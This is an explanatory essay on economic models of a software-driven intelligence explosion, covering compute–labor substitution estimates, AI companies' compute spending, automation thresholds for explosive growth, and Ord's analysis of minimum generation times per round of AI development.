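Whitfill and Wu consider φ > 1 implausible, because a fixed team of human researchers could then set off an explosion without any automation. In their model, σ below 1 therefore practically rules out a software-driven explosion. (The condition for the wider economy is different, because there the stock of machines can grow too.)

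Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's historical estimates for three subfields of AI research and get a φ of about 0 and a λ of 1.4. If σ is above 1, the sum is 1.4 and growth explodes. If σ is exactly 1 and γ, compute's share of research spending, is two thirds, the sum is only 0.47. Growth would then explode only if γ were below about 0.29. These numbers are very uncertain. The 90% intervals for λ/(1 − φ), which has to exceed 1 for an explosion when σ is above 1, run from 0.38 to 3.2 across the three subfields.

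The dispute over Anthropic's productivity figures also depends largely on σ. Suppose that γ is two thirds, λ is 1, and a worker who is five times as fast counts as five workers. Doubling research effort then requires a 40-fold increase in labor if σ is about 0.7, an eightfold increase if σ is 1, and a fivefold increase if σ is about 2. All three values of σ would be somewhat higher if part of overall progress came from buying more chips, which faster researchers do not affect.

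### Estimates from four AI companies

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the spending of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 data points, each covering one company in one year. Their method relies on the price of compute relative to wages. If that price falls to a tenth, a company that minimizes its costs uses 10^σ times as much compute per employee. That is about three times as much at σ = 1/2, ten times at σ = 1 and 380 times at σ = 2.58.

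The estimate of 2.58 comes from the version of the model described above, in which compute itself is an input to research. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over the decade, and the companies bought so much more of it that its share of spending rose. Companies do this when compute is a good substitute for labor.

In the other version, researchers need experiments close in size to the largest training runs. The number of these experiments is proportional to research compute divided by training compute. The estimate of σ then falls to −0.10. σ cannot be negative in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0, and a σ of 0 would mean that labor cannot replace experiments at all.

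The two results differ because compute became cheaper while large experiments became more expensive. For example, if the largest run grows 1,000-fold while the price of compute falls to a tenth, an experiment that is always a hundredth the size of the largest run costs 100 times as much as before. The companies kept paying for large experiments even though the price of those experiments rose faster than wages. A company does this when it cannot replace large experiments with more researchers.

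Whitfill and Wu repeated both estimates with other samples and methods.

| Data and method | σ if researchers need compute | σ if they need near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Only 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Local wages used to isolate the effect of prices | 2.77 | 0.13 |
| Adjusted compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

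They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but counting better algorithms as a further fall in the price of compute gives a σ of 0.89 (last row), which is below 1, though not statistically significantly. The evidence that compute and labor are substitutes is therefore weaker than it would be if σ were 2.58 in every specification. The estimates for near-frontier experiments stay close to 0 or below it, but they depend heavily on a guess about research compute.

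### How AI companies divide their compute

Whitfill and Wu had estimates of the compute used to train released models, but not of the compute used for research. They assumed that research compute was always one third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. They call this their coarsest variable.

Epoch AI has since published better figures for three companies. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares what the companies spent on R&D compute with the estimated cost of training the models they released. Wu also co-wrote the study of σ.

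| Company | R&D compute spending | Share that went to final training runs | Everything else, relative to final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | 9.4 times |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | 7.1 times |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | 3.4 times |

"Everything else" includes experiments, computer-generated training data and models that the companies never released. It cost between three and nine times as much as the final training runs, rather than a third as much. The comparison is not exact, because some of this spending is not for experiments, and chips often sit idle between experiments. Research therefore takes a smaller share of the calculations than of the money. The cost of the training runs is also uncertain. But correcting for these problems is unlikely to bring OpenAI's ratio close to one third.

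A wrong ratio does not necessarily make the estimates of σ wrong. If research compute was always nine times training compute, every observation shifts by the same factor and σ stays the same. The ratio can also differ between companies, because the method allows for lasting differences between them. The estimates are wrong only if the ratio changed over time, which cannot be determined from figures for about one year per company. If research took a growing share of compute, for instance, compute per employee rose faster than Whitfill and Wu assumed, and their estimate of 2.58 would be too low.

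The estimate for near-frontier experiments is more fragile. Assuming that research compute is always a third of training compute fixes the number of near-frontier experiments, which is one of the two inputs whose relationship the economists want to measure. All the information about σ then comes from changes in headcount, which includes sales and office staff. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be "badly wrong".

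The spending figures show that AI companies consider exploration worth a lot of compute. OpenAI's records from August 2026 suggest that its researchers still want more compute. When the company restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, the number of chips allocated to reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on models of that class fell by 59% in a week. Other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. Researchers evidently had other experiments waiting, though the shift doesn't show how valuable those experiments were.

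### Davidson's case against a tight limit

Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that compute would probably not stop a software intelligence explosion until late. He starts from the ceiling on research effort when σ is below 1, which is γ^(−σ/(1−σ)) times today's effort if compute is fixed and labor is unlimited. Davidson sets γ at one half, while the last column of the table uses Ho and Whitfill's two thirds.

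| σ | Ceiling with γ at 1/2 | Ceiling with γ at 2/3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 0.67 | 4 | 2.3 |
| 0.71 | 6 | 2.8 |
| 0.83 | 32 | 8 |
| 0.87 | 102 | 15 |
| 0.91 | 1,024 | 58 |

A study of US manufacturing estimated the elasticity of substitution (σ) between capital and labor at about 0.7. If the same value held for AI research, unlimited AI labor could speed up algorithmic progress at most about sixfold. Davidson finds any ceiling below 10 implausible, given everything that unlimited superhuman researchers could do, and thinks σ for AI research is most likely between 0.83 and 1. But this reasoning starts from an intuition about the ceiling, which also depends on compute's share (γ). If that share is two thirds, a σ of 0.83 gives a ceiling of 8, below his minimum. He concedes that a skeptic could accept a low ceiling.

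Davidson's more direct argument is that smarter researchers need less compute because they think of better ideas, design more informative experiments, and stop failing experiments early. Estimates of σ from other industries measure the effect of hiring more workers, not better or faster ones. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster AI would progress if all of a company's researchers were as good as its best one instead of its median one. The median guess was six times. These are only eight guesses, but they concern a difference that Whitfill and Wu's data cannot capture, since they treat all employees as equally skilled.

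Better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If a company can train a model of a given quality with half the compute, it can run twice as many experiments on models of that quality. In Whitfill and Wu's formula, K then becomes A · K. Doubling A doubles both inputs, so research effort doubles and the condition for an explosion becomes φ + λ > 1, whatever the value of σ, including 0. This is the most important objection to their model, because the compute input that causes the bottleneck is no longer fixed.

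Better algorithms don't let a company run more experiments on a fixed stock of chips if those experiments require models nearly as good as its best one. The algorithms also improve the largest training runs, so the models used in experiments have to be better too.

Davidson replies that the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell over the past decade, because the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of AI chips. Progress did not slow, as it should have if it depended on these experiments. This is good evidence against the strictest kind of bottleneck, but the number of researchers also grew, and chips became concentrated in a few companies. In 2024, OpenAI paid for plenty of compute for experiments beyond its final training runs.

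He also expects AI workers to reorganize research around scarce compute within days or weeks, instead of the years that human organizations need. Progress could come from several directions, including better tools built around existing models, so an explosion would need only one route that takes little compute. In an extreme case, AI workers could do an experiment's arithmetic in their heads. But this would not ease the bottleneck if the supply of chips is fixed, because AI workers run on chips too and would use far more computing power to do the arithmetic than the experiment itself would.

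In 2025 Davidson estimated a 10% to 40% chance of a software-driven explosion despite compute limits. He defined such an explosion as software improvements equivalent to at least 100,000 times more training compute, achieved within a year and without extra hardware.

### Methods that work only at large scale

A laboratory with enough compute for ten frontier-size runs could test ten ideas at full size or 10,000 ideas at a thousandth of that size. It could also screen 5,000 ideas on small models and then test the best five at full size. Smarter researchers would help most with the screening, because they would choose better ideas and learn more from the small runs.

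Screening methods on small models fails for those whose advantage appears only in large models. One example is the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Chan and colleagues cite research showing that it brings large gains when training uses a lot of compute but relatively small gains when training uses little. A company that tested only on small models might have ranked the transformer below a method that stops helping as models grow.

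Researchers can reduce this problem by testing a method at several small sizes and extending the trend. They have predicted the performance of much larger models this way, even from very small ones. But a trend is reliable only if nothing new happens beyond the sizes tested, and researchers can't confirm that without a large run. Large runs would limit progress far less if one could confirm 50 improvements together than if each improvement needed its own.

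Methods that depend on scale also affect the historical estimates of φ and λ. Compute grew rapidly during the years those estimates cover, so part of the progress credited to researchers may have been possible only because models were getting bigger. With a fixed stock of chips, the same researchers might achieve less.

METR (2026), in a note on the paper by Cunningham and colleagues, reviews possible limits on data, experiments and compute for training or running models. It does not find the evidence for any of these limits overwhelming, and it cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. It is most uncertain about how better models affect the pace of algorithmic progress.

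### What AI researchers name as limits

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organizations in August and September 2025. Compute came up as a limit in 11 interviews and data in five. Some researchers saw the shortage of compute as an engineering problem that companies could solve by building more, while others thought physical limits might prevent explosive growth.

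Fifteen of the 25 distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected ideas to be harder to automate. Two of them thought the hard part was telling good ideas from bad ones, since AI can already produce many ideas. Recognizing bad ideas reduces the compute that research needs, because those ideas don't have to be tested.

One researcher at a leading company called human time a key constraint that would disappear once models could judge their own answers. Another, who had left such a company, guessed that $100,000 of compute might do work that would cost $1 million in researchers' salaries. If thinking became that cheap, experiments would account for most of the cost of research, as Baumol's argument implies.

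The interviews show which limits researchers see, but not how much each one slows research. Field and colleagues did not choose participants at random, and only 25 of the 182 people they invited took part. The interviews were also done before AI agents took over most of the coding, so human time may now be less of a limit and compute more of one. Data may have become less of a limit in mathematics and programming, where models can learn from their own attempts because a computer can check the answers.

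### An experiment to measure σ

Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly assigned compute budgets and measuring how much the researchers improve algorithms. To estimate σ, an experiment would also have to vary the amount of labor. This is much easier with AI agents, since a company can put one agent or 100 on the same problem.

The company could ask teams of agents to reduce the compute needed to train a model to a fixed standard. It would randomly assign each team a number of agents and a compute budget for experiments, separate from the compute that runs the agents. Comparing teams that differ only in the number of agents would show how much extra labor helps when compute for experiments is fixed. Comparing them with teams that have more of both would show whether research has diminishing returns to effort even when neither input is scarce, which λ measures.

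The variation has to be large. The table shows how much research effort rises when labor increases but compute stays fixed, with γ set to one half.

| σ | 4 times the labor | 100 times the labor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 1.9 | 5.3 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 10 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 30 |

The results for σ = 0.8 and σ = 1 would be almost impossible to tell apart with four times the labor, but would differ by nearly a factor of two with 100 times the labor. However, copies of the same agent may duplicate each other's work, which would look like a shortage of compute unless the company also varied the agents' speed or capability.

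The company would then have to test the best methods on much larger models. If improvements found with little compute held up at that scale, near-frontier experiments would matter less than Whitfill and Wu's lower estimate suggests. If most of them disappeared, the σ measured on small models would be too high. Only a few companies have enough compute for this test, and they would have to take it from the research they use to compete with one another.

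## Conditions for explosive growth when some tasks stay unautomated

Whether research can keep accelerating depends on both σ and how quickly machines take over the remaining tasks while the supply of AI labor grows. Economists studied part of this problem long before AI could do research, by asking what limits discovery when there are plenty of ideas to try.

### More ideas than anyone can test

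*Recombinant growth* (Weitzman, 1998) models each new idea as a combination of old ones, much as plant breeders cross existing varieties. Researchers can combine each successful new idea with all the existing ones, so the number of possible ideas grows faster and faster.

The essay *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* gives an example that starts with 100 ideas, which can be combined into 4,950 pairs. If 1% of the pairs yield a good idea, testing them all adds 49 ideas, which create another 6,076 pairs to test. Five rounds after the start there are 1.6 million untested pairs, and one round later there are 153 million. At $1 million per test, testing those 153 million pairs would cost about seven times what the United States produces in a year. From then on, the number of discoveries depends only on how many tests the economy can pay for.

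An AI system that only proposes ideas would add little once there are more ideas than can be tested. A system that picks out the most promising ideas would help more, but only until nearly every test succeeds. For discovery to keep accelerating, the capacity to test ideas has to grow faster and faster too.

This conclusion assumes that the share of good combinations stays the same. In Weitzman's model, growth can stop if ideas become harder to combine, and it can become infinite if they become easier to combine. In Charles Jones's 2021 version, ideas vary in quality, and beating the best one so far gets explosively harder. The number of possible combinations also grows explosively, which offsets this and keeps growth steady. Jones's model assumes that researchers can sort through all the combinations without using any resources. If sorting through each one took resources, progress would slow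 down.

### Automating part of research, more of it each year, or all of it

Aghion and colleagues ask how automation changes the capacity to turn ideas into results. They combine research tasks as Benjamin Jones does for a single laboratory, with σ below 1, but the number of machines grows with the economy. Let a be the automation share and L the number of human researchers. As machines become plentiful, research effort approaches

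R = L · (1 − a)^(−1/(1−σ)).

This formula no longer includes the number of machines, and it gives the same ceiling as for an AI company with unlimited computing power. If a stays at 90% and σ is 1/2, that ceiling is 100 times what the researchers could achieve alone. Once effort reaches this ceiling, it grows only as fast as the number of researchers. With φ below 1, the growth of ideas speeds up temporarily and then returns to its old rate. The stock of ideas can still end up much larger than it would have been without automation, for example ten times as large if φ is −1.

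Now suppose that machines take over a constant fraction q of the remaining tasks each year, and that the number of researchers grows at rate n. In the long run, ideas grow at the rate

g = (q/(1−σ) + n) / (1 − φ).

Automating a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year makes growth faster, but the growth rate stays constant even as the automated share approaches 100%. New Things Under the Sun's *What if we could automate invention?* illustrates this with an example in which each step of technological progress takes twice as much work as the last. If the number of inventors grows by 0.7% a year, each step takes a century. If machines also take over 2.3% of the remaining tasks each year, people can concentrate on fewer tasks, and the labor available for each one grows by 3% a year. Each step then takes 23 years, whether machines do 1% of the tasks or 99%, because the time depends on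 how fast the remaining tasks are automated.

That example assumes fixed proportions (σ = 0). At σ = 1/2, effort would grow by 5.3% a year and each step would take about 13 years, but growth still would not accelerate.

Once machines do every research task, the pace of research again depends on the number of machines, and a richer economy can build more of them. In Aghion and colleagues' model, growth then explodes if φ is above 0. In a simplified version, the stock of ideas becomes infinite after 1/(φ·g) years, where g is the initial growth rate of ideas. If g is 5% a year, that takes 40 years with φ at 0.5 and 200 years with φ at 0.1. If φ is 0 or less, growth does not accelerate even under full automation.

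With σ below 1, the difference between automating 99% of research and automating all of it is therefore the difference between steady and explosive growth. At σ = 1 there is no such break, and partial automation can be enough. Suppose machines do half of the tasks both in research and in producing goods, and φ is 1/2. Growth then explodes if output rises faster than the square root of the stock of ideas. (The published proof of the general result contained a mistake, which Philip Trammell found and corrected.)

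### Feedback through software, chips and output

Davidson and colleagues also begin with σ = 1, but they follow several feedback loops at once. AI labor in their model is the work that AI can do on the available chips. It grows when the economy buys more chips, when chips improve, and when better algorithms get more work out of the same chips. Four automation shares determine whether growth explodes: f_Y in the production of goods and services, f_S in software research, f_H in hardware research and f_A in research on all other technology. The condition is

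f_Y + f_S + 5f_H + 0.53f_A > 1.

The left-hand side is the percentage by which AI labor eventually grows in response to an initial increase of 1%. At σ = 1, that initial increase raises the effort in each sector by f%, and each sector passes it on differently:

- In goods and services, output rises by f_Y%, and the economy buys that much more computing power.
- In software research, 1% more effort eventually makes algorithms about 1% better, so the same chips do f_S% more work.
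- In hardware research, 1% more effort eventually makes chips about 5% better, which gives 5f_H%.
- In other research, 1% more effort raises productivity by about 0.32%. Higher productivity also leads companies to invest more, so output rises by 0.32% divided by labor's share of income. With a labor share of 60% this comes to 0.53%, and the extra output pays for more chips.

If the total is above 1, each round of feedback is larger than the one before. The returns to research, which are λ/(1 − φ) in the idea production function, come from historical estimates. Chips have the highest return because they kept improving rapidly with far less growth in the number of researchers than the same improvement would have required at the returns seen elsewhere.

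| Where AI takes over tasks | Share of tasks needed for explosive growth |
|---|---|
| All four sectors equally | 13% |
| Hardware research only | 20% |
| Software research only | About 100% |
| Other research only | Not possible, since the total is at most 0.53 |

The last row agrees with Aghion's result for full automation, because a return of 0.32 corresponds to a φ well below 0. The other loops compensate for this low return. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues report that automating 8% of tasks in every sector would double the long-run growth rate, and automating 13% would make growth explosive. Such a steep rise is typical of feedback. If each round is half the size of the one before, the total is twice the initial effect, and if each is nine tenths the size, the total is ten times the initial effect.

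The 13% threshold depends heavily on the return to hardware research. If that return were 1 instead of 5, AI would have to take over 28% of tasks in every sector. The historical figure comes from decades when engineers could keep shrinking transistors, and it may not hold as they approach physical limits. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives rough odds that each loop could sustain an acceleration alone: about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. These odds are judgments, not estimates from data, but they also make software the least certain of the three.

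In a simple simulation, Davidson and colleagues automate all of software research and 5% of the tasks in the other sectors. This brings the total to about 1.33, and output becomes infinite within six years. The closer the total is to the threshold of 1, the slower the process, which may take many decades just above 1.

### How bottlenecks weaken the feedback

Both the 13% threshold and the six-year simulation leave out bottlenecks. At σ = 1, a 1% increase in AI labor raises effort by f%, however much AI labor there already is. When σ is below 1, the effect shrinks as AI labor becomes plentiful. Davidson and colleagues call this "endogenous dampening".

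Its size follows from the formula for research effort. Let M be AI labor, spread evenly over the automated share a of the tasks, while L human researchers do the rest. Then

R = [ a^(1/σ) · M^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − a)^(1/σ) · L^((σ−1)/σ) ]^(σ/(σ−1)).

The elasticity of R with respect to M, written ε here, is the percentage by which effort rises when AI labor rises by 1%. It equals the first term in the brackets divided by the sum of the two. At σ = 1/2 this simplifies to

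ε = a² / [ a² + (1 − a)² · M/L ].

With 90% of tasks automated, a² is 0.81 and (1 − a)² is 0.01. The table shows effort as a multiple of what the researchers would achieve without AI.

| AI labor relative to human labor | Research effort | Elasticity ε | Gain from doubling AI labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.99 | 98% |
| 100 | 55 | 0.45 | 29% |
| 10,000 | 99 | 0.01 | 0.4% |

The top row assumes that people work only on the unautomated tenth of the tasks, which would then get far more labor per task than the automated ones. In practice, people would also help with the automated tasks until AI labor reached nine times human labor. With equal amounts of human and AI labor, this would make effort 2 and the elasticity 0.5. It doesn't affect the other rows.

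Replacing each f with ε gives the new condition for explosive growth. If AI can do 90% of the tasks in all four sectors and σ is 1/2 everywhere, the total is about 3.4 when AI labor is 100 times human labor, far above the threshold of 1. The total falls below 1 once AI labor exceeds about 530 times human labor. An economy that started with ten times as much AI labor as human labor and doubled its AI labor every year would reach that point in less than six years. The explosion would thus end because of the growth it had caused, though research effort would by then be at 87% of its ceiling.

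Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* warns against relying too much on results like this. No single model can capture every bottleneck, but a modeler who keeps adding them until the model produces familiar growth rates may be choosing the result in advance. Epoch AI now expects explosive growth in a wider range of scenarios than before. The calculation above partly assumes its conclusion, because it holds the automation share at 90% while AI labor grows more than fiftyfold.

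### How fast automation has to spread

Suppose instead that AI keeps taking over new tasks. Let u be the ratio of unautomated to automated tasks, (1 − a)/a, and let m be AI labor per human researcher, M/L. The elasticity can then be written for any σ below 1 as

ε = 1 / [ 1 + u^(1/σ) · m^((1−σ)/σ) ].

It stays constant if the product of the two powers does. Growth in AI labor per person, m, raises the product, and a fall in the ratio of unautomated to automated tasks, u, lowers it. The two effects balance when u falls in proportion to m^(−(1−σ)), so for the feedback to keep its strength, u must fall at least (1 − σ) times as fast as m grows.

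If AI labor per person doubles every year and σ is 1/2, the ratio of unautomated to automated tasks has to halve every two years. Starting from 90%, the share of tasks automated would have to reach 94.7% after two years, 97.3% after four and 99.7% after ten.

AI labor may well grow faster than that. The world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022, and better algorithms have cut the training compute needed for a given level of performance by about two thirds a year, according to figures that Davidson and colleagues cite. If better algorithms cut the compute needed to run AI systems at the same rate, the two trends together multiply potential AI labor by about ten each year. The table shows the required pace for both growth rates.

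| σ | Ratio must halve every … if AI labor doubles yearly | Automation share after five years, from 90% | Ratio must halve every … if AI labor grows tenfold yearly | Automation share after five years, from 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 16 months | 99.2% | 5 months | 99.998% |
| 1/2 | 2 years | 98.1% | 7 months | 99.96% |
| 3/4 | 4 years | 95.5% | 14 months | 99.4% |
| 0.9 | 10 years | 92.7% | 3 years | 96.6% |

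Meeting the condition keeps the elasticity at its current level, which produces explosive growth only if that level is already high enough. An elasticity of 0.45 easily exceeds the threshold if it holds in all four sectors, but in software research alone it contributes just 0.45, which is too little for explosive growth.

Keeping up also gets harder as growth accelerates. In an explosion, AI labor grows at a rising rate, so the ratio has to fall at a rising rate too. If automation proceeds at a steady pace, AI labor eventually grows too fast for it to keep up, ε falls towards zero, and growth settles at the constant rate that Aghion and colleagues found. Their result is compatible with Davidson's, because explosive growth requires automation that speeds up or becomes complete. Aghion and colleagues also include an early version of the escape condition, applied to the production of goods.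 In a footnote, they credit Pascual Restrepo with showing that if automation is fast enough relative to investment, capital's share of income approaches 100% and labor stops being a constraint.

### What could sustain the pace

Stated without reference to time, the condition is that at σ = 1/2, every hundredfold increase in AI labor per person must cut the ratio of unautomated to automated tasks tenfold. Starting from 90% automation, two such increases would have to raise automation to 98.9% and then to 99.9%. Whether this happens depends on where the extra AI labor comes from. Buying more chips to run existing models adds labor but no new abilities, while training better models can add both. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* models this link between labor and abilities, which an explosion would need.

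The fastest recorded change comes from Anthropic, where the share of research and development work that needed more than high-level human supervision fell from 99% to 74% between March and August 2026. If the share kept falling at that rate, it would halve about once a year, which is twice as fast as the two-year example requires but slower than tenfold growth in AI labor would require. The figures come from one company whose work is mostly cognitive, and they cover only five months at the start of the process. They are weak evidence about how quickly the last few percent would be automated, and people still do the high-level supervision.

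A task can also look automated when AI does only the easy part of it. *Does AI speed up research?* reports that in March 2026, AI agents could find improvements to leading algorithms worth about a week of expert work, but running an agent twice did not yield two weeks' worth. The essay compares such an agent to a robot that picks only the low apples on a tree, whereas a person who had picked as many could go on to the higher ones. Agents have improved since March, but as long as some of this pattern persists, AI labor will be overstated if it is measured by the number of agent copies, and so will the automation share if it counts every task that looks automated.

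Incentives could slow automation too. Companies invest in research partly for the profits they can earn before a competitor overtakes them, and faster innovation leaves less time to earn those profits. Aghion and colleagues show that if each innovation needs a machine step followed by a human step, making the machine step extremely fast can reduce the private return on human research to zero. Innovation then tapers off because nobody pays for the human step.

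*Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) finds a milder effect in a model where companies choose how distant the ideas they combine are. Distant combinations fail more often but lead to larger advances. Under some conditions, automating more research tasks at first leads companies to combine more distant ideas, but beyond a certain point they return to small improvements because competitors would soon overtake a large advance. Knowledge may still grow faster because innovations arrive more often, or its growth may rise and then fall. A company that uses its discoveries internally, as AI developers often do, has less reason to worry about being overtaken than one that depends on selling a patented product. Governments can also pay for research that companies would not.

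### Whether the last tasks are the hardest

The last tasks to be automated are hard for machines almost by definition, but they need not be hard for people. This matters because people do them until then. In their slides *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), Jones and Tonetti assume that the tasks machines take over next are, on average, those with the highest labor costs, at which people are least productive. They connect this to Moravec's paradox, that machines often do easily what people find hard, such as long calculations, and struggle with what people do without effort, such as handling unfamiliar objects.

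If that order holds in research, the remaining tasks are a weaker bottleneck than in the table above, where all tasks are equal. Suppose people are four times as productive at the last tenth of the tasks as they are in the table. With 100 times as much AI labor as human labor and σ at 1/2, the elasticity is 0.76 instead of 0.45, and the ceiling on research effort is 400 instead of 100. Automating those last tasks would also help less than automating the earlier ones did.

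Some research steps do not follow this order, because they are slow for people and machines alike. Animal studies and long clinical trials are plausible examples. If people are only a quarter as productive at the last tenth of the tasks, the elasticity falls to 0.17 and the ceiling to 25.

Full automation does not necessarily remove bottleneck steps. Aghion and colleagues give the example of power plants, whose efficiency has improved only modestly and is limited by Carnot's theorem, a law of physics that caps how much heat an engine can turn into work. Greater intelligence cannot raise that cap. In the formula, a task that machines can do but cannot speed up holds back research in the same way as an unautomated one. The ratio that has to keep falling should therefore include steps such as growing cells, even after robots perform them.

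## Feedback loops with a minimum time per round

Davidson, Aghion and their colleagues model explosive growth with continuous equations, in which an improvement in AI speeds up research immediately. In practice, a company has to find a better method, train a model with it, test the model and put it to work before the model can help with research. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the length of one such round the "generation time", a term from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions.

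Continuous equations are often accurate enough for feedback loops. If a microphone stands 30 meters from its loudspeaker, the feedback grows in steps of about a tenth of a second, often too short for people to notice. But a round of AI development can take months or years, and Ord shows that this changes which kinds of growth are possible.

### Rounds of equal length

Suppose capability A starts at 1 and grows according to dA/dt = A², with time in years. It reaches infinity after one year. Now suppose instead that a company completes one round a year and each round adds A² to capability. After one year, capability is 2. The table continues this example and adds three other rules for the size of the gain.

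| Years | Add 1 each round | Double each round | Add A² each round | Multiply by 2^A each round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 42 | 2,048 |
| 4 | 5 | 16 | 1,806 | about 10^620 |
| 5 | 6 | 32 | 3,263,442 | a number with more than 10^619 digits |

The last column grows very fast but never reaches infinity, because only finitely many rounds fit before any given date and each one adds a finite amount. The same is true if rounds get shorter, as long as they never get shorter than some minimum.

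Doubling times can be misleading here. In the column that adds A², capability doubles about once in the first year and almost 11 times in the fifth, so the doubling time falls from a year to about a month and continues towards zero. Someone who fitted a continuous equation to those numbers might predict infinite capability within a few years, even though every round still takes a year. Ord gives a similar warning about monthly growth rates of 10%, then 20%, then 30%. If that pattern continued, capability would be about 310 times as high after a year but would never become infinite.

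### Ord's two conditions

Ord's theorem says when capability can reach infinity at a finite date, which Ord calls a singularity. It happens if two conditions hold, and only then:

- The times of infinitely many rounds add up to a finite total.
- The gains from those rounds add up to more than any finite amount.

A singularity requires both conditions. If the first round takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year and so on, the rounds become arbitrarily short, but their total time grows without limit. The company completes about 12,000 rounds in ten years and 272 million in 20, but never infinitely many in a finite time, so there is no singularity even if capability grows as in the last column of the table.

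If the rounds instead take 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 of a year and so on, infinitely many of them fit into about 20 months. Capability then becomes infinite even if the gains per round shrink as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, because those gains have no finite total. About 43 minutes before this singularity, capability would have risen by only ten times the first round's gain.

The theorem also doesn't specify what A measures. An AI system's average time between mistakes could go to infinity just because its success rate on a fixed set of tasks reached 100%. Ord points out that METR's published time horizons behave somewhat like this, so an infinite horizon would not show that a system was better than people at everything.

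### Solomonoff's four years

In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a loop that meets both conditions. Computing speed had been doubling at regular intervals. Suppose AI systems take over the research behind this, and the next doubling takes two years. The AI researchers then run twice as fast, so the following doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on:

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years.

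After four years, computing speed would be infinite. The roboticist Hans Moravec later found that speed could become infinite in a finite time without doubling each round. It is enough for the machines of round n to be n² times as fast as the first ones, but not if they are only n times as fast.

Ord considers the example instructive but impractical, because faster chips have required more and more researchers and money, and a new generation takes time to manufacture. The next table shows what happens to Solomonoff's loop if rounds stop getting shorter.

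| Shortest possible round | Computing speed after 4 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| No minimum | Infinite | |
| 1 month | 64 times | 262,144 times |
| 3 months | 32 times | 512 times |
| 6 months | 16 times | 64 times |

With a one-month minimum, the first five doublings happen at exactly the times given by Solomonoff's sum, and then the pace levels off at one doubling a month. Any minimum time per round rules out infinite growth, which hardly anyone expects. The length of the minimum matters far more than its existence, since a one-month minimum still allows a 262,144-fold increase in five years.

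Ord notes that growth can still be faster than exponential while rounds are getting shorter, and can stay so for longer if each round brings a larger proportional gain than the last. Large gains can also come in very few rounds. Ord adds that even a tenfold speed-up with no further acceleration would produce a decade of progress each year and could be dangerous.

### What sets the minimum for AI

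The loops through which AI could improve AI have very different generation times. In Ord's examples, designing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique that prints the finest patterns on today's chips, takes decades. Improving pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, takes months. Rewriting the scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and instructions, can take seconds. Fine-tuning also avoids pretraining, since it adjusts an existing model. If a company requires testing before it uses a new model, that adds time to any of these loops.

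Ord doesn't expect the short loops to get around the minimum for long, because each covers only a small part of what makes AI good at research and its gains run out quickly. Suppose an agent rewrites its own scaffold and becomes 20% more capable, then 10%, then 5%, with each gain half the size of the last. The total gain never exceeds about 46%, however fast the rewrites are, so the loop fails Ord's condition on gains. To go further, the company needs a better model, which requires a longer loop.

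Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. In Ord's sketch of an explosion, progress is exponential at first, at the pace of human research. As AI takes over the research, rounds get shorter and growth accelerates. Once rounds reach their minimum length, growth becomes exponential again, at a much higher rate, if each round still improves AI by the same percentage. Progress finally levels off as AI approaches some upper limit. This seems plausible, but Ord has no data on how short the important rounds could become, and suggests requiring AI companies to report their current generation times, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning.

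### Retraining from scratch

Several researchers have asked how much training runs would slow a software-driven intelligence explosion. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, whose work Ord discusses, considered AI systems that repeatedly shorten the training of their successors. Davidson gives figures in Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note written when training a leading model took about three months.

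The note's first calculation starts from an estimate that, after full automation, AI software has to double in quality about five times before the pace of progress doubles. Retraining adds a sixth doubling, because the training run also has to become twice as fast. The company can use the extra efficiency to train an equally good model in half the time, provided that it can spread the work over enough chips. Acceleration therefore takes about 20% longer. Retraining matters more in an extreme scenario where one doubling of software would have been enough, because the company then needs two.

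A simple spreadsheet model in the same note gives a much larger delay. In one version, software goes to infinity five months after full automation if improvements take effect at once. If the company has to retrain, it takes 16 months when the first training run lasts 100 days and ten months when it lasts 30 days. The results differ mainly because companies in the earlier calculation shorten their training runs gradually as progress speeds up, while in the spreadsheet full automation arrives when runs are still long. Retraining would thus slow a sudden explosion more than a gradual one.

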